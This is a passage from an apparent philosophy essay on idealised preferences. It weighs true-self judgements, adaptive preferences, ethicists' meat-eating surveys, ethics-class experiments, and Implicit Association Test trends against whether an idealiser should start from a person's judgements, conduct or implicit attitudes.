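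Lee and Feldman's replication, with 803 Americans recruited online, supported both findings it tested. Whether a change was good or bad accounted for 20 to 22 per cent of the variation, less than in the original, but the effect of politics was much larger than before, at 35 per cent. Lee and Feldman had changed the rating scale and let people call themselves independents, so the figures for politics aren't strictly comparable. They left out the third study, partly because it touched on religion, so their results don't directly confirm the answers about the Christian. They also found that participants saw slightly more of the true self in behaviour that participants thought society approved of.

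However, *Reply to decision letter #372*, an answer to reviewers, reports that participants rated good and bad changes almost identically for how far they reflected the surface self. People may therefore think that a good change reveals who someone is without thinking that a bad change is merely superficial.

De Freitas and colleagues found the same tendency in Americans with a low opinion of humanity, and in three cultures that put more weight on people's ties to one another. But critics such as Lawrence Hirschfeld have questioned whether the idea of a true self holds across cultures. Strohminger replies to Hirschfeld in *A friendly desultory philippic*. The writer Noah Millman had a simpler complaint about Pierpont's case. He thought the real Pierpont was the man in conflict, since the desires and the repression were both his. The multiple-choice question included "none of the above" as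 an answer, but did not include "both".

Even with these reservations, the results should worry an idealiser. A liberal and a conservative can hear the same facts about the Christian and disagree about who he really is, without either being mistaken about his psychology. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) argues that such beliefs also explain why people's moral views affect whether they think someone has shown weakness of will. Miss Watson's neighbours would presumably have called Huck weak more readily than Twain's modern readers do.

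Observers tend to locate a person's true self in whichever attitude they approve of, though none of this shows that there is no true self. If an idealiser relies on her sense of who Huck really is to decide which of his attitudes Huck+ should keep, she is probably choosing according to her own values. Arpaly can accept this, because she thinks that Huck's moral reasons don't depend on what he wants. A subjectivist can't, because she hoped to explain what is valuable by starting from people's attitudes. She would do better to ask how much of the person's life each attitude explains, which she can investigate without approving of either. In the Christian's case, though, both attitudes may well explain a great deal.

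### Endorsement under stigma

The Christian wants not to want men. If a desire is a person's own only when he endorses it, as Frankfurt claimed, the Christian's attraction is as foreign to him as the unwilling addict's craving is to the addict. Many people would say the cases are quite different, because heroin is ruining the addict's life and there is nothing wrong with being attracted to men. A subjectivist who agrees with them has to find the difference in the man's own attitudes or in how he came to have them.

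The obvious place to look is the Christian's upbringing. He and Huck both learned from the people around them to condemn the better part of themselves, but Huck's society taught him to look down on others, while the Christian's taught him to be ashamed of himself. Philosophers discuss cases like the Christian's as adaptive preferences, which are attitudes that people form by adjusting to oppression or a lack of options. A woman whose family has never let her study may say she doesn't want to. If doing well is just getting what one wants, her family could ensure that she does well by teaching her to want very little. Many subjectivists have taken this as a reason to idealise preferences.

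Information would help in some of these cases. The Christian may believe that his attraction is an illness, that prayer will remove it, or that men like him are never happy. If he knew these beliefs were false, he might no longer wish to be different. But his wish may depend mainly on his belief that God forbids sex between men. Whether there is such a God is a question of fact, so his idealised self would know the answer. A religious observer and an atheist will disagree about the answer, so they will reach opposite conclusions about what he would want.

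Accurate information might even support his wish to lose the attraction. If his neighbours would drive him out of town for loving a man, an adviser who knew this might well want him to lose it too. An idealiser can soften this result by distinguishing wanting to lose the attraction out of shame from wanting to lose it out of fear. Better information might remove the shame and leave the fear, and he would then regard losing the attraction as a sacrifice he had to make to live where he does. He might prefer to move, but if he couldn't, the adviser would still want him to lose the attraction, as his persecutors do.

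Some philosophers therefore add an autonomy condition that excludes attitudes produced by oppression. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to use this or any other ideal condition to erase or replace such attitudes. He also thinks subjectivists don't need to, because a theory without idealisation can already explain why these people's well-being involves more than getting what they have learned to want. It might, for example, count everything else the person cares about. The woman who says she has no wish to study may want to read her own letters and earn her own money, and she may come to love studying if she gets the chance. We can then say that her family has harmed her without pretending that she secretly wants to go to school.

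Lemaire seems right that erasing attitudes can remove too much of a person. The Christian's shame came from the same people as his faith, his friends and much of what he enjoys, and an idealised self without any of these would be a stranger to him. A milder test would be to tell him exactly how he acquired the wish to be different and see whether he keeps it. Nora's ideal of never raising her voice failed a test like this once she saw how much of it was fear of resembling her mother. The Christian's wish might pass, since he may already know who taught him to resist his desires and be grateful to them. If an idealiser still sets his wish aside, she is relying on her own view of homosexuality, which may be correct, and not on what he would want on reflection.

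## People who judge meat-eating wrong and go on eating it

Huck behaved better than his principles, but most people suspect that they behave worse than theirs. Professional ethicists are a good group to study for this because their job is to think about principles. For *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states in 2009. They got replies from 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments.

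The professors were asked to rate how morally good or bad it is to eat the meat of mammals regularly, on a nine-point scale with "morally neutral" in the middle. Later they were asked whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated eating mammals' meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
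| Had eaten it, among those who rated it bad | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Had eaten it, among the rest | 52% | 37% | 51% |
| Said they never ate it | 27% | 20% | 13% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating meat bad, but the groups differed so little in what they had eaten that the differences could be due to chance. In every group, though, those who condemned meat were less likely to have eaten it. If only 19 per cent of ethicists had condemned it, as among professors outside philosophy, and those who did and didn't condemn it had each eaten meat at the same rates as before, about 47 per cent of ethicists would have had meat the night before instead of 37. So their opinions may have made a difference of about ten points, which could easily go undetected in a survey of this size.

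Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and reported in 2019 that ethicists condemned eating meat more than other professors did and said they ate less of it. More than a quarter of the American professors who called eating meat bad had eaten it the night before, which still needs explaining. Among female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81 per cent called it bad and 38 per cent had eaten it the night before.

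On other subjects, opinions sometimes matched conduct even less well. Schwitzgebel and Rust sent the professors up to three emails that seemed to come from students. Professors who thought it bad not to answer students replied to 63 per cent of the emails, and the rest replied to 61 per cent. Ethicists favoured giving to charity most strongly, but they reported giving about the same share of their income as professors outside philosophy. Their views about how much a professor should give also predicted their own giving less well than other professors' views did.

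Voting showed a different pattern. Ethicists voted no more often than anyone else, but those who thought voting important voted more than those who didn't, whereas professors outside philosophy voted equally often whatever they thought of it. Schwitzgebel and Rust point out that we would expect this if ethicists use their skills to justify habits they already have. Over all the measures combined, no group was very consistent, and ethicists were about as consistent as everyone else.

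### What an hour of teaching changed

Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, think such results challenge the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral behaviour. But a survey can't show the effect of reasoning, since ethicists may have differed from other professors before they ever studied ethics. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) instead ran an experiment, reported in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* Peter Singer, who is well known for arguing against eating meat, and Bradford Cokelet expected that teaching students about the ethics of eating meat would make them buy less of it. Schwitzgebel, who had surveyed the professors, expected no detectable effect.

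Researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses in California into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating factory-farmed meat does not justify the animals' suffering. These students discussed the article for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant and got a link to an optional film with footage from farms. The other group did the same with an article and a film about giving to charity. The assignment was only partly random. In the spring, the researchers opened places in matched discussion groups a few at a time, so chance largely decided which group each student joined, but they couldn't do this in the autumn.

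About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. The researchers obtained receipts for 495 students who had paid for food with their student cards. Before the class, 52 per cent of each group's purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat. Afterwards the figure fell to 45 per cent in the meat group and stayed at 52 per cent in the charity group. Hardly anyone became a vegetarian, but many students seem to have bought meat a little less often for at least several weeks.

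Another measure showed no effect. The researchers gave the students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and in both groups only 10 per cent of those who used one chose something without meat. Too few students used the vouchers for this to overturn the result from the receipts, but it is a reason for caution. Arguments can also backfire, as students who had read Singer's case for giving money away instead of spending it on luxuries were slightly less likely than the meat group to plan to avoid luxuries.

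The effect in the earlier experiment might have come entirely from the film, or from the teaching assistants, since everyone who taught the meat classes was a vegetarian. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore showed the film to about half of 730 students and used assistants with various diets. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, and the rise was as large without the film as with it. Meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent of purchases among students who saw the film, and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who didn't. The fall was about the same whether the assistants ate meat or were vegetarians.

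So the reading and discussion probably had some effect on their own, though the fall without the film only just reached statistical significance. The researchers had receipts from only 113 of the students, and compared them with students who weren't taking the courses rather than with a randomly chosen control group. The film may have changed what students bought without changing their opinions any further. That would fit Brandt's emphasis on vividness, but with so few receipts the difference could be due to chance.

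Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave economics students at another Californian college a talk about how meat affects the climate and health. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent of the students' purchases, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. But *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) cites a later follow-up in which Jalil's team found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points that lasted three years.

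Hankins and colleagues also ran two small experiments in Britain. In one, 73 per cent of people who watched a film about the environmental costs of meat spent a free voucher on a vegetarian or vegan sandwich, compared with 29 per cent of those who watched one about renewable energy. In the other, about 20 per cent of students who watched a film about meat chose the vegan menu for a formal dinner, and nobody in the control group did. The experiments had 39 and 102 participants, and each person chose a single meal, so the results are weak evidence about anyone's habits.

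### How far intentions carry over

Psychologists have looked for the same gap in many other kinds of conduct. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that changed people's intentions and then measured what they did. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75 per cent of untreated people, but outdid only about 64 per cent of them in behaviour. Both figures would have been 50 per cent if the treatments had done nothing.

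By this standard, the first meat class did quite well. It changed students' opinions about whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical by 0.35 standard deviations, and their plans to choose something else by 0.16. The fall in meat purchases, converted to the same scale by a standard formula, was about 0.15, so the class changed purchases about as much as plans. The comparison is rough because the researchers had receipts for only some of the students.

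It is less clear that the students bought less meat *because* they had changed their minds. Their agreement that eating meat is unethical barely predicted what they bought afterwards (a correlation of 0.13 in the expected direction), and their stated plans predicted it only a little better (0.22). Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some students may already have thought meat-eating wrong and now planned to act on it, while others may have found ham less appealing.

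In a more discouraging trial, members of the American public watched either a 20-minute documentary about the harms of eating meat or a motivational speech. Twelve days later they answered what they thought was an unrelated survey. According to Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, even very large changes in intention did not change what people ate.

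Newer meta-analyses of attempts to reduce meat-eating differ in their results. Hankins and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which appeals to students' conscious decisions reduced meat-eating, although most such studies rely on what people say they eat or intend to eat. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, which summarises a meta-analysis restricted to the most rigorous randomised trials, concludes that no approach is well validated for meat and animal products as a whole.

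Getting people to eat less red and processed meat seems easier than getting them to eat fewer animal products overall. Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* gives an effect of 0.25 for trials aimed only at red and processed meat, more than three times the effect of trials aimed at all animal products. But people who give up beef may just eat more chicken. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, also objects that the analysis leaves out small studies and relies on a good deal of guesswork in coding effect sizes.

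### Why someone might condemn meat and order the lamb

Suppose Martin, an ethicist, rates eating meat as bad and orders lamb that evening. He may be akratic, thinking as he orders that he ought to have the risotto. Like the smokers on Mindanao, he may have planned that morning to refuse meat. The survey couldn't detect this, because nobody asked the professors what they had thought about eating meat while they were eating it.

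In the follow-up experiment, students could anonymously pledge at the end of each class to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In the later questionnaire, 248 said they had pledged and 189 said they had kept the pledge, so up to a quarter may have broken it within a day. Breaking the pledge looks like weakness of will in Holton's sense, unless the students had good reason to reconsider.

Some people also describe their own failure to live up to their moral judgments. *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2013), a blog post by Schwitzgebel, quotes Randy Cohen, who wrote a newspaper column on ethics. Cohen offered the excuse that nobody expects sports writers to hit a curveball, but called it a self-serving rationalisation. He said that writing the column had not made him virtuous but had made him "acutely aware of my own transgressions".

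Alternatively, Martin may hold his judgement so weakly that he gives it up when he sees the menu. The students' opinions changed a lot after one class. In the first experiment, the share who called eating factory-farmed meat unethical ranged from 27 to 59 per cent depending on which assistant had taught them, and opinions that vary this much with the teacher may not be firm. Among the professors, those who condemned meat more strongly were less likely to have eaten it, and none of the twelve who called it "very morally bad" had done so. But the scale measured how bad they thought it was, not how sure they were, and a person can be certain that something is slightly bad.

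Martin may also have condemned eating meat because people in his department do. The professors certainly misreported some things in their own favour. About 40 per cent of the philosophers who weren't on the American Philosophical Association's membership list claimed to be members. Of the people who said they ate meat at one meal a week, 21 per cent had eaten it the previous evening, though one meal a week would put the figure at 14 per cent at most. Among the students, the share who took the pledge ranged from 5 to 79 per cent across classes. In one class a student announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

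Still, more than a quarter of the professors who condemned eating meat admitted that they had eaten it the night before, which they would probably not have done if they had condemned it only to look good. The students in the first experiment cannot have bought less meat to impress the researchers either, since nobody had told them that anyone would look at their receipts.

Alternatively, Martin's judgement may be less demanding than it seems. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked about eating meat *regularly*, and one dinner isn't a habit. They also asked whether it was bad, not whether it was wrong, and someone can think a thing is bad but permissible. The ethicists' average rating was 4.0, on a scale where 5 is neutral and 3 is "somewhat morally bad". Martin may object to factory farming and know that his lamb grew up on a hillside. The students' behaviour fits this explanation too, since most cut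 down on meat without giving it up, as people would if they had concluded only that they should eat less.

A modest judgement of this kind probably explains much of the gap over meat. It doesn't work as well for charity, where the professors named a figure. Ethicists who thought a typical professor should give something put the amount at about 5.9 per cent of income on average, but those who gave anything gave about 3.7 per cent. To find out which explanation fits a particular person, a researcher would have to ask him soon after he ate meat whether it was wrong to eat it and how sure he was.

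### Which Martin to idealise

An idealiser who starts from what Martin says begins with a man who opposes eating meat, while one who starts from what he orders begins with a man who likes lamb and cares a little about sheep. Given the full facts about slaughterhouses, the first Martin+ will probably want Martin to give up meat, but the second may only want him to buy it from a better farm. The choice of starting point would matter even more for a whole profession. Ethicists' answers show far more opposition to meat than those of professors outside philosophy, but the two groups did not differ much in whether they ate meat at their last dinner.

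Whether an idealiser should start from Martin's judgement or his conduct depends on why the two differ. If he is akratic, he would want the idealiser to go by his judgement. If he condemned meat-eating only for show, what he eats is better evidence of what he cares about. If he holds his judgement weakly, he may have no settled attitude for the idealiser to improve. And if he thinks only that people should eat less meat, having meat for dinner doesn't conflict with his judgement, and an idealiser who treats him as a lapsed vegetarian has misunderstood him. The voting results suggest a further difficulty. If ethicists shape their opinions to fit their habits, an idealiser who starts from their opinions may unknowingly be starting from their conduct.

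But conduct can change too. The students received a little of what idealisers recommend, which was some facts, an argument and time to think about it. Their opinions changed and so, to some extent, did what they bought for lunch. An idealiser who had inferred their preferences from October's receipts would have been slightly out of date by December. As with Lonnie and the 7-Up, she can sometimes observe how information and reflection change what people want, instead of having to imagine it.

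She would still need to know why the students changed. Their assigned reading argued for only one side, although the assistants raised objections in class, and Schwitzgebel and colleagues can't say how much of the effect came from argument, emotion or the example of other people. The students' December lunches are a better guide than their October ones to what their idealised selves would want if the facts and arguments moved them, but not if they were mainly trying to fit in with their classmates.

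## Implicit and stated attitudes to social groups, 2007 to 2024

Martin knows whether he ordered the lamb, but many psychologists think that people also have attitudes they can't easily report, which affect quick reactions that nobody fully controls. A man may honestly say that he likes gay and straight people equally and still respond a little more warmly to straight people. If so, an idealiser has to decide how to treat these reactions, as well as conduct that lags behind a person's judgement.

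The main tool for finding such reactions is the Implicit Association Test, which dates from the late 1990s. Morehouse and Banaji (2024), in *The Science of Implicit Race Bias*, use "implicit bias" for attitudes and stereotypes that work partly outside a person's awareness or control. Charlesworth and Banaji (2022) describe the body-weight version of the test in *Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes*. A person presses one of two keys to sort silhouettes of fat and thin people and words such as "joyful" and "poison". In one round, thin people share a key with good words, and fat people share the other with bad words. In another round, the pairings are reversed. Most people are faster when thin people share a key with good words.

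The score, called D, is the difference between a person's average times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of all his times, which measures how much they vary. If he averages 700 milliseconds with the first pairing and 820 with the second, and the standard deviation is 300, his score is 120 divided by 300, or 0.4. A score of zero means the pairing made no difference to his average speed.

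The explicit measure is a single question with seven possible answers. Respondents can say they strongly, moderately or slightly prefer thin people to fat people (scored 3, 2 and 1), like both equally (0), or slightly, moderately or strongly prefer fat people to thin people (−1, −2 and −3).

Anyone can take both measures on the website of Project Implicit, a non-profit run by researchers. About three quarters of visitors up to 2020 came because of an assignment at school or work. Of the 9.5 million respondents between 2007 and 2024, two thirds were women, about four fifths had been to college, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one.

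Different people visit the site every month, so the results don't follow individuals over time. To keep changes in the mix of visitors from looking like changes in attitudes, the researchers reweight the answers by gender, race, education, age and politics. For example, if liberals made up 65 per cent of visitors in 2007 and 55 per cent in 2020, each liberal would count for slightly less than one person in 2007 and slightly more in 2020. The researchers also checked that the trends were similar among first-time visitors, and among people who had come for an assignment and people who had not. But reweighting can't make the volunteers a representative sample of Americans or correct for characteristics that nobody recorded.

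### How far attitudes moved

*Patterns of Implicit and Explicit Attitudes V*, a working paper by Charlesworth, Doyle and Banaji (2026), extends the American series to the end of 2024. The table gives average bias at the start and end of the series, with seasonal swings and random noise removed. Positive numbers show bias towards the group that society usually favours, such as straight, white or young people.

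| | Explicit bias, 2007 to 2024 | Change | Change in standard deviations (own arithmetic) | Implicit bias, 2007 to 2024 | Change | Change in standard deviations (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.61 to 0.08 | −86% | −0.42 | 0.31 to 0.12 | −61% | −0.38 |
| Race | 0.31 to −0.01 | −102% | −0.31 | 0.33 to 0.25 | −24% | −0.18 |
| Skin tone | 0.27 to 0.09 | −66% | −0.20 | 0.32 to 0.28 | −12% | −0.09 |
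| Disability | 0.56 to 0.32 | −42% | −0.27 | 0.49 to 0.52 | +8% | +0.09 |
| Age | 0.53 to 0.36 | −33% | −0.15 | 0.44 to 0.44 | +1% | +0.03 |
| Body weight | 0.96 to 0.65 | −33% | −0.29 | 0.42 to 0.48 | +13% | +0.15 |

Explicit bias fell on every topic. The fall for sexuality was equivalent to about half the respondents moving one step down the seven-point scale. Explicit race bias fell by slightly more than 100 per cent because the average passed zero, but not everyone became neutral. At the end of 2024, on average, liberals slightly preferred Black people (−0.10) and conservatives slightly preferred white people (0.22).

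Implicit bias fell a great deal for sexuality and much less for race, and it hardly changed for age and disability. The apparent rise for body weight is doubtful, because the researchers replaced pictures of faces with silhouettes in 2010. With the silhouettes alone, the average was already 0.47 that year.

*International stability and change in explicit and implicit attitudes* (Kurdi, Charlesworth and Mair, 2025) found a similar pattern among 1.4 million people in 33 countries between 2009 and 2019. Explicit bias fell on all five topics studied, by between 18 per cent for body weight and 43 per cent for sexuality. Implicit bias fell by 36 per cent for sexuality, stayed about the same for race, age and body weight, and rose by 20 per cent for skin tone. In *Study finds global downturn in bias against stigmatized groups* (University of Illinois College of LAS, 2025), Kurdi said he was surprised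 that implicit attitudes could change so fundamentally in such a short time. He thought the likely causes of the change in attitudes to gay people included social movements, people coming out, and more varied portrayals in the media.

### Whether implicit attitudes lag behind

For some topics, percentages exaggerate how far people's automatic attitudes seem to lag behind the ones they report. In 2007 the average explicit bias about sexuality was about 0.5 standard deviations from zero and the average implicit bias was about 0.6, so changes of the same size would have removed a larger share of the explicit bias. Charlesworth and colleagues don't express the changes in standard deviations, but dividing each change by the spread of scores over the whole period gives 0.42 for explicit and 0.38 for implicit bias about sexuality, which is hardly any lag.

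For race, explicit bias fell by 0.31 standard deviations and implicit bias by 0.18. Random error in the implicit test could explain part of this difference, because it spreads out people's scores without moving the average, which makes a change look smaller in standard deviations. But to explain the whole difference, random error would have to account for about two thirds of the variation in implicit scores, even if the explicit question had no error at all. For age and disability, explicit bias fell and implicit bias didn't, which is also strong evidence that implicit bias lags behind.

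Percentages also depend on where zero is. On the explicit question, zero clearly means that someone says he likes both groups equally. Unsafe Science's *When 0≠0*, by a critic of the implicit test, argues that researchers have assumed that a D score of zero is unbiased, when they should have found out how people who treat both groups equally score. If such people averaged 0.2 on the race test, the fall from 0.33 to 0.25 would have removed about 60 per cent of the bias, not 24. Changes measured in standard deviations don't depend on the choice of zero, which is another reason to prefer them here.

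### The reversal after 2020

Charlesworth and Banaji had forecast that implicit bias about sexuality could disappear as early as mid-2022 if the old trend continued. Instead, the 2.5 million people who took the tests between 2021 and 2024 showed slightly more bias over time on every topic, on both implicit and stated measures. Implicit bias rose by 9 per cent for sexuality, 6 per cent for race, 13 per cent for skin tone and 13 per cent in a newer test about transgender people.

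Some of the percentage rises in explicit bias are much larger, but they are misleading. Explicit race bias rose by 79 per cent because the average moved from −0.04 to −0.01 on a seven-point scale, which is still a very slight preference for Black people. None of the overall rises reached a tenth of a standard deviation (own arithmetic again), so they reversed only a small part of the earlier change in attitudes to race and sexuality.

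Some groups changed more than the averages did. Explicit bias about sexuality barely changed overall, but among conservatives it rose from 0.82 to 1.11, while liberals moved a little further towards preferring gay people. Some of this could reflect changes in who calls themselves conservative. If moderates dropped the label, those who kept it would look more biased even if nobody had changed their mind. Younger people, whose bias had fallen fastest before 2020, also moved more than older people. They slightly preferred gay people in 2021 (−0.17) but were almost neutral by the end of 2024 (−0.01).

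Other surveys suggest that the reversal extends beyond visitors to one website. The share of Americans who told Gallup that gay relationships are morally acceptable fell from 71 per cent in 2022 to 64 per cent in 2023, according to The New Civil Rights Movement's *Anti-Gay Bias Surges ‘Sharply’* (2026).

Charlesworth and colleagues also looked for the month in which each trend changed direction. For five of the six older topics, implicit bias changed direction between April and August 2020. Explicit bias about race, skin tone, disability and body weight did so about a year later, between April and December 2021. For sexuality, implicit and explicit bias changed direction within a month of each other. Implicit attitudes may therefore have changed direction first, although they moved less than explicit ones over the whole period.

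This analysis was exploratory, and mid-2020 was an unusual time, with schools closed and large protests against racism. Charlesworth and Banaji had noticed that implicit race bias fell unusually low between June and December of that year, so part of the later rise in race bias may have been a return to normal.

Nobody knows why attitudes reversed. Charlesworth and colleagues suspect that the pandemic, economic insecurity and political hostility made people more anxious and more willing to blame other groups, but they proposed this explanation after the fact. Bias about sexuality rose no faster in states that had voted more heavily for Donald Trump in 2020. It also did not consistently follow rises in bias about transgender people, as it should have if hostility had spread from one group to the other.

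### What a score says about one person

An average over hundreds of thousands of people can be informative even if each person's score is unreliable, because random errors largely cancel out. But an idealiser usually wants to know about a particular person. Replication Index's *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?* (2025) argues that the test became popular before anyone had validated it as psychologists usually validate tests of individuals. Project Implicit itself warns against using the test for diagnosis.

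People can be slow for different reasons. Kyle LaFollette and colleagues reanalysed the results of more than 115,000 people on 39 topics, using each person's speed and accuracy to separate how easily he found the right answer from how sure he needed to be before pressing the key. According to Chicago Booth's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*, people tend to be more cautious with the unfamiliar pairings, which raises their scores. Two people may both score 0.4, one because he finds it hard to put fat people with good words and the other because he is afraid of making a mistake.

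Averaging wouldn't remove this problem if most people are cautious in the same way. But the caution may be related to bias. Case Western Reserve University's *Researchers of the Department of Psychological Sciences challenge the mechanism* reports that caution was also the best predictor of the preferences people admitted to. That is hard to explain if caution is only a general habit of taking care.

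Psychologists have also argued for years about whether implicit scores predict what people do. Jordan Axt and colleagues, who included both defenders and critics of implicit measures, agreed on a test in advance and ran it with 2,114 white Americans. *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (2026) reports that people's answers to direct questions explained about 45 per cent of the variation in how they treated Black and white people, and that implicit measures explained about another 2.5 per cent.

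*Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* (Dolan, 2026) describes tasks in which participants shared small sums of money with Black and white partners, judged CVs with typically Black or white names, and chose among job applicants. On average, participants favoured white people on the implicit measures but slightly favoured Black people in their behaviour. About 7 per cent both had extreme pro-white scores and discriminated against Black people.

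These were low-stakes online tasks, and some participants may have guessed their purpose. People also did not behave very consistently from one task to another. Axt and colleagues want research in organisations where people have to answer for their decisions. Still, the results make it hard to argue that the implicit score reveals what someone is really like and that their own report hides it.

The explicit question has a different weakness, which matters more for idealised preference accounts. It is about liking, and a person can like one group more without thinking that it deserves better treatment. A man might feel more at home among straight people but be firmly committed to equal rights for gay people. Another might like both groups equally but oppose same-sex marriage on religious grounds. So the explicit score doesn't measure the values someone endorses on reflection, and the difference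 between the explicit and implicit scores doesn't measure how far they fall short of those values.

Questions about policy come closer to measuring commitment. The Advocate's *Fewer young Americans support LGBTQ+ protections, survey finds* reports that support for laws against discrimination fell from 80 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 in 2015 to about 70 per cent in 2025. Young people's commitment to equality therefore seems to have weakened along with their liking for gay people, though a large majority still supported the laws. But the survey doesn't show whether the people who took the implicit test wanted to react differently.

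### Alief and in-between belief

In 2010 Eric Schwitzgebel, who surveyed the ethics professors, imagined someone who really is committed to equality but has biased reactions. Juliet is a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that there are no racial differences. Yet when she looks round a new class, the Black students never strike her as the bright ones. She is more surprised when a Black student says something clever than when another student does. When she helps to choose an office manager, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a Black applicant is able.

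The philosopher Tamar Gendler would say that Juliet believes the races are equally intelligent but has an *alief* that conflicts with her belief. Gendler introduced this word in 2008 for an automatic response that combines a way of seeing something, a feeling about it and a readiness to act. Her best-known example is the glass walkway that juts out over the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it is safe, or they wouldn't have paid to step on to it, but many of them see the long drop, feel dread and are ready to back away. Telling them how strong the glass is doesn't help much, because aliefs depend on habit and association rather than evidence, but walking on glass every day probably would.

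The attitude series partly fits this account. Implicit bias about sexuality fell quickly while many Americans were getting used to gay friends, relatives and television characters. But Gendler's division between belief and alief may be too sharp, since the correlation between implicit and explicit scores varies widely by topic, from 0.45 for sexuality to only 0.12 for age. People's automatic reactions to gay people seem to have quite a lot to do with their opinions of them.

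Schwitzgebel rejects the division. He thinks that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and judge in certain ways across a wide range of situations. Juliet has some of the dispositions of a person who believes in equality and lacks others, so it isn't quite true either that she believes in it or that she doesn't. He calls this in-between belief. Similarly, the most accurate way to describe a man who is generous with large sums and mean with small ones is to say when he gives and when he doesn't.

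The two accounts give an idealiser different starting points. On Gendler's account, Juliet has a settled view about equality, and her alief is a separate mental state that the idealiser might put aside. If we extend Schwitzgebel's account from beliefs to values, Juliet only partly values equality, and her reactions are some of the evidence of how much she values it.

Others go further than Gendler and treat implicit bias as no part of a person's values. Psychologists often take this for granted. Calvin Lai's Diversity Science Lab, for example, says on its website that hidden biases create a gap between what people value and what they do. The philosopher Neil Levy calls implicit attitudes "patchy endorsements" because they respond to some reasons but not to many others that a real belief would respond to. He doubts that they express where a person stands. Michael Brownstein disagrees, and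 argues that implicit biases can reflect what a person cares about even if she would reject them on reflection.

Brownstein's view seems too strong for a single slow reaction to a picture, but it is more plausible for Juliet, whose reactions recur in class after class and affect whom she hires. A D score is a poor measure of how much of a person's life a bias influences.

### Whether an idealiser may discard the implicit attitude

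An idealiser who wants to know what Juliet+ would want could leave Juliet's bias out from the start. One argument for this is that an association isn't a preference, so it has no place in an account of idealised *preferences*. That is true, but an association can still produce a preference. If Juliet feels more at ease with a white applicant and wants to hire him for that reason, the idealiser has to decide what to do with that preference.

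The series gives little support to another argument, that Juliet's bias is left over from attitudes she has given up and will fade in time. It compares different people each year, so it can't show that anyone's reactions are catching up with their opinions. If the exploratory analysis is right, implicit attitudes also changed direction in 2020, before stated attitudes did, so we could as easily treat them as an early sign of what people would later say. An idealiser who trusted the direction of change before 2020 would have had to trust the opposite direction a year or two later.

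A third argument is that the bias came from Juliet's surroundings and not from her. In *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, Galvan and Payne (2024) see implicit bias as an effect of unequal policies and practices on people's minds. If they are right, we may want to blame Juliet less. But her stated attitudes have a social origin too. Kurdi and colleagues think something general, such as the spread of egalitarian norms, best explains why explicit bias fell on every topic. Some people may have come to accept those norms, while others may only have learned what to say. So, as with the Christian's shame, knowing where an attitude came from doesn't settle whether to keep it.

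Frankfurt would argue that Juliet has disowned the bias. But a rule that discards disowned attitudes would sometimes discard the better attitude, as it did with the Sandra who wished she craved heroin. In the test about transgender people, the average respondent was further from neutral on the explicit question (0.38 standard deviations) than on the implicit test (0.26). Some people may therefore say that they much prefer people who are not transgender but show little sign of it in their reactions, which, like Huck's, would be kinder than their opinions.

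The best argument is Sobel's, which appeals to accurate forecasts. Juliet wants a capable office manager, and her reactions make her underestimate the Black applicants. Juliet+ knows how well each applicant would do the job. If she still felt a slight doubt about the best one, she would know that the doubt was mistaken. The idealiser can therefore set aside Juliet's preference for a weaker white applicant without claiming that her bias isn't really hers, and without assuming that racial equality is valuable.

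This argument has limits, because knowing the facts doesn't always remove an association. Juliet+ would know that Black Americans are poorer on average than white Americans and more likely to go to prison, and that knowledge might lead her to keep associating Black people with misfortune. Information also can't correct a preference that doesn't rest on a mistake. Suppose two applicants are equally good, and Juliet prefers the white one because she expects to be more comfortable sharing an office with them. She might be right about that, at least for the first few months.

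Juliet thinks that people shouldn't lose jobs because of their race, and this conviction affects what she teaches, how she votes and how she wants to treat her students, far more than a slight unease with a stranger affects her life. If Juliet+ learned that the unease came from an association she could see no reason for, she would presumably want Juliet to give it no weight. This is the same reason for favouring Sandra's wish to be free of heroin, and it depends on what Juliet cares about. It wouldn't apply to a manager with the same score who was happy to choose his staff by how comfortable they made him feel. An idealiser who also discarded the manager's reaction would need another argument, perhaps about what the manager owes the applicants rather than what he would want.

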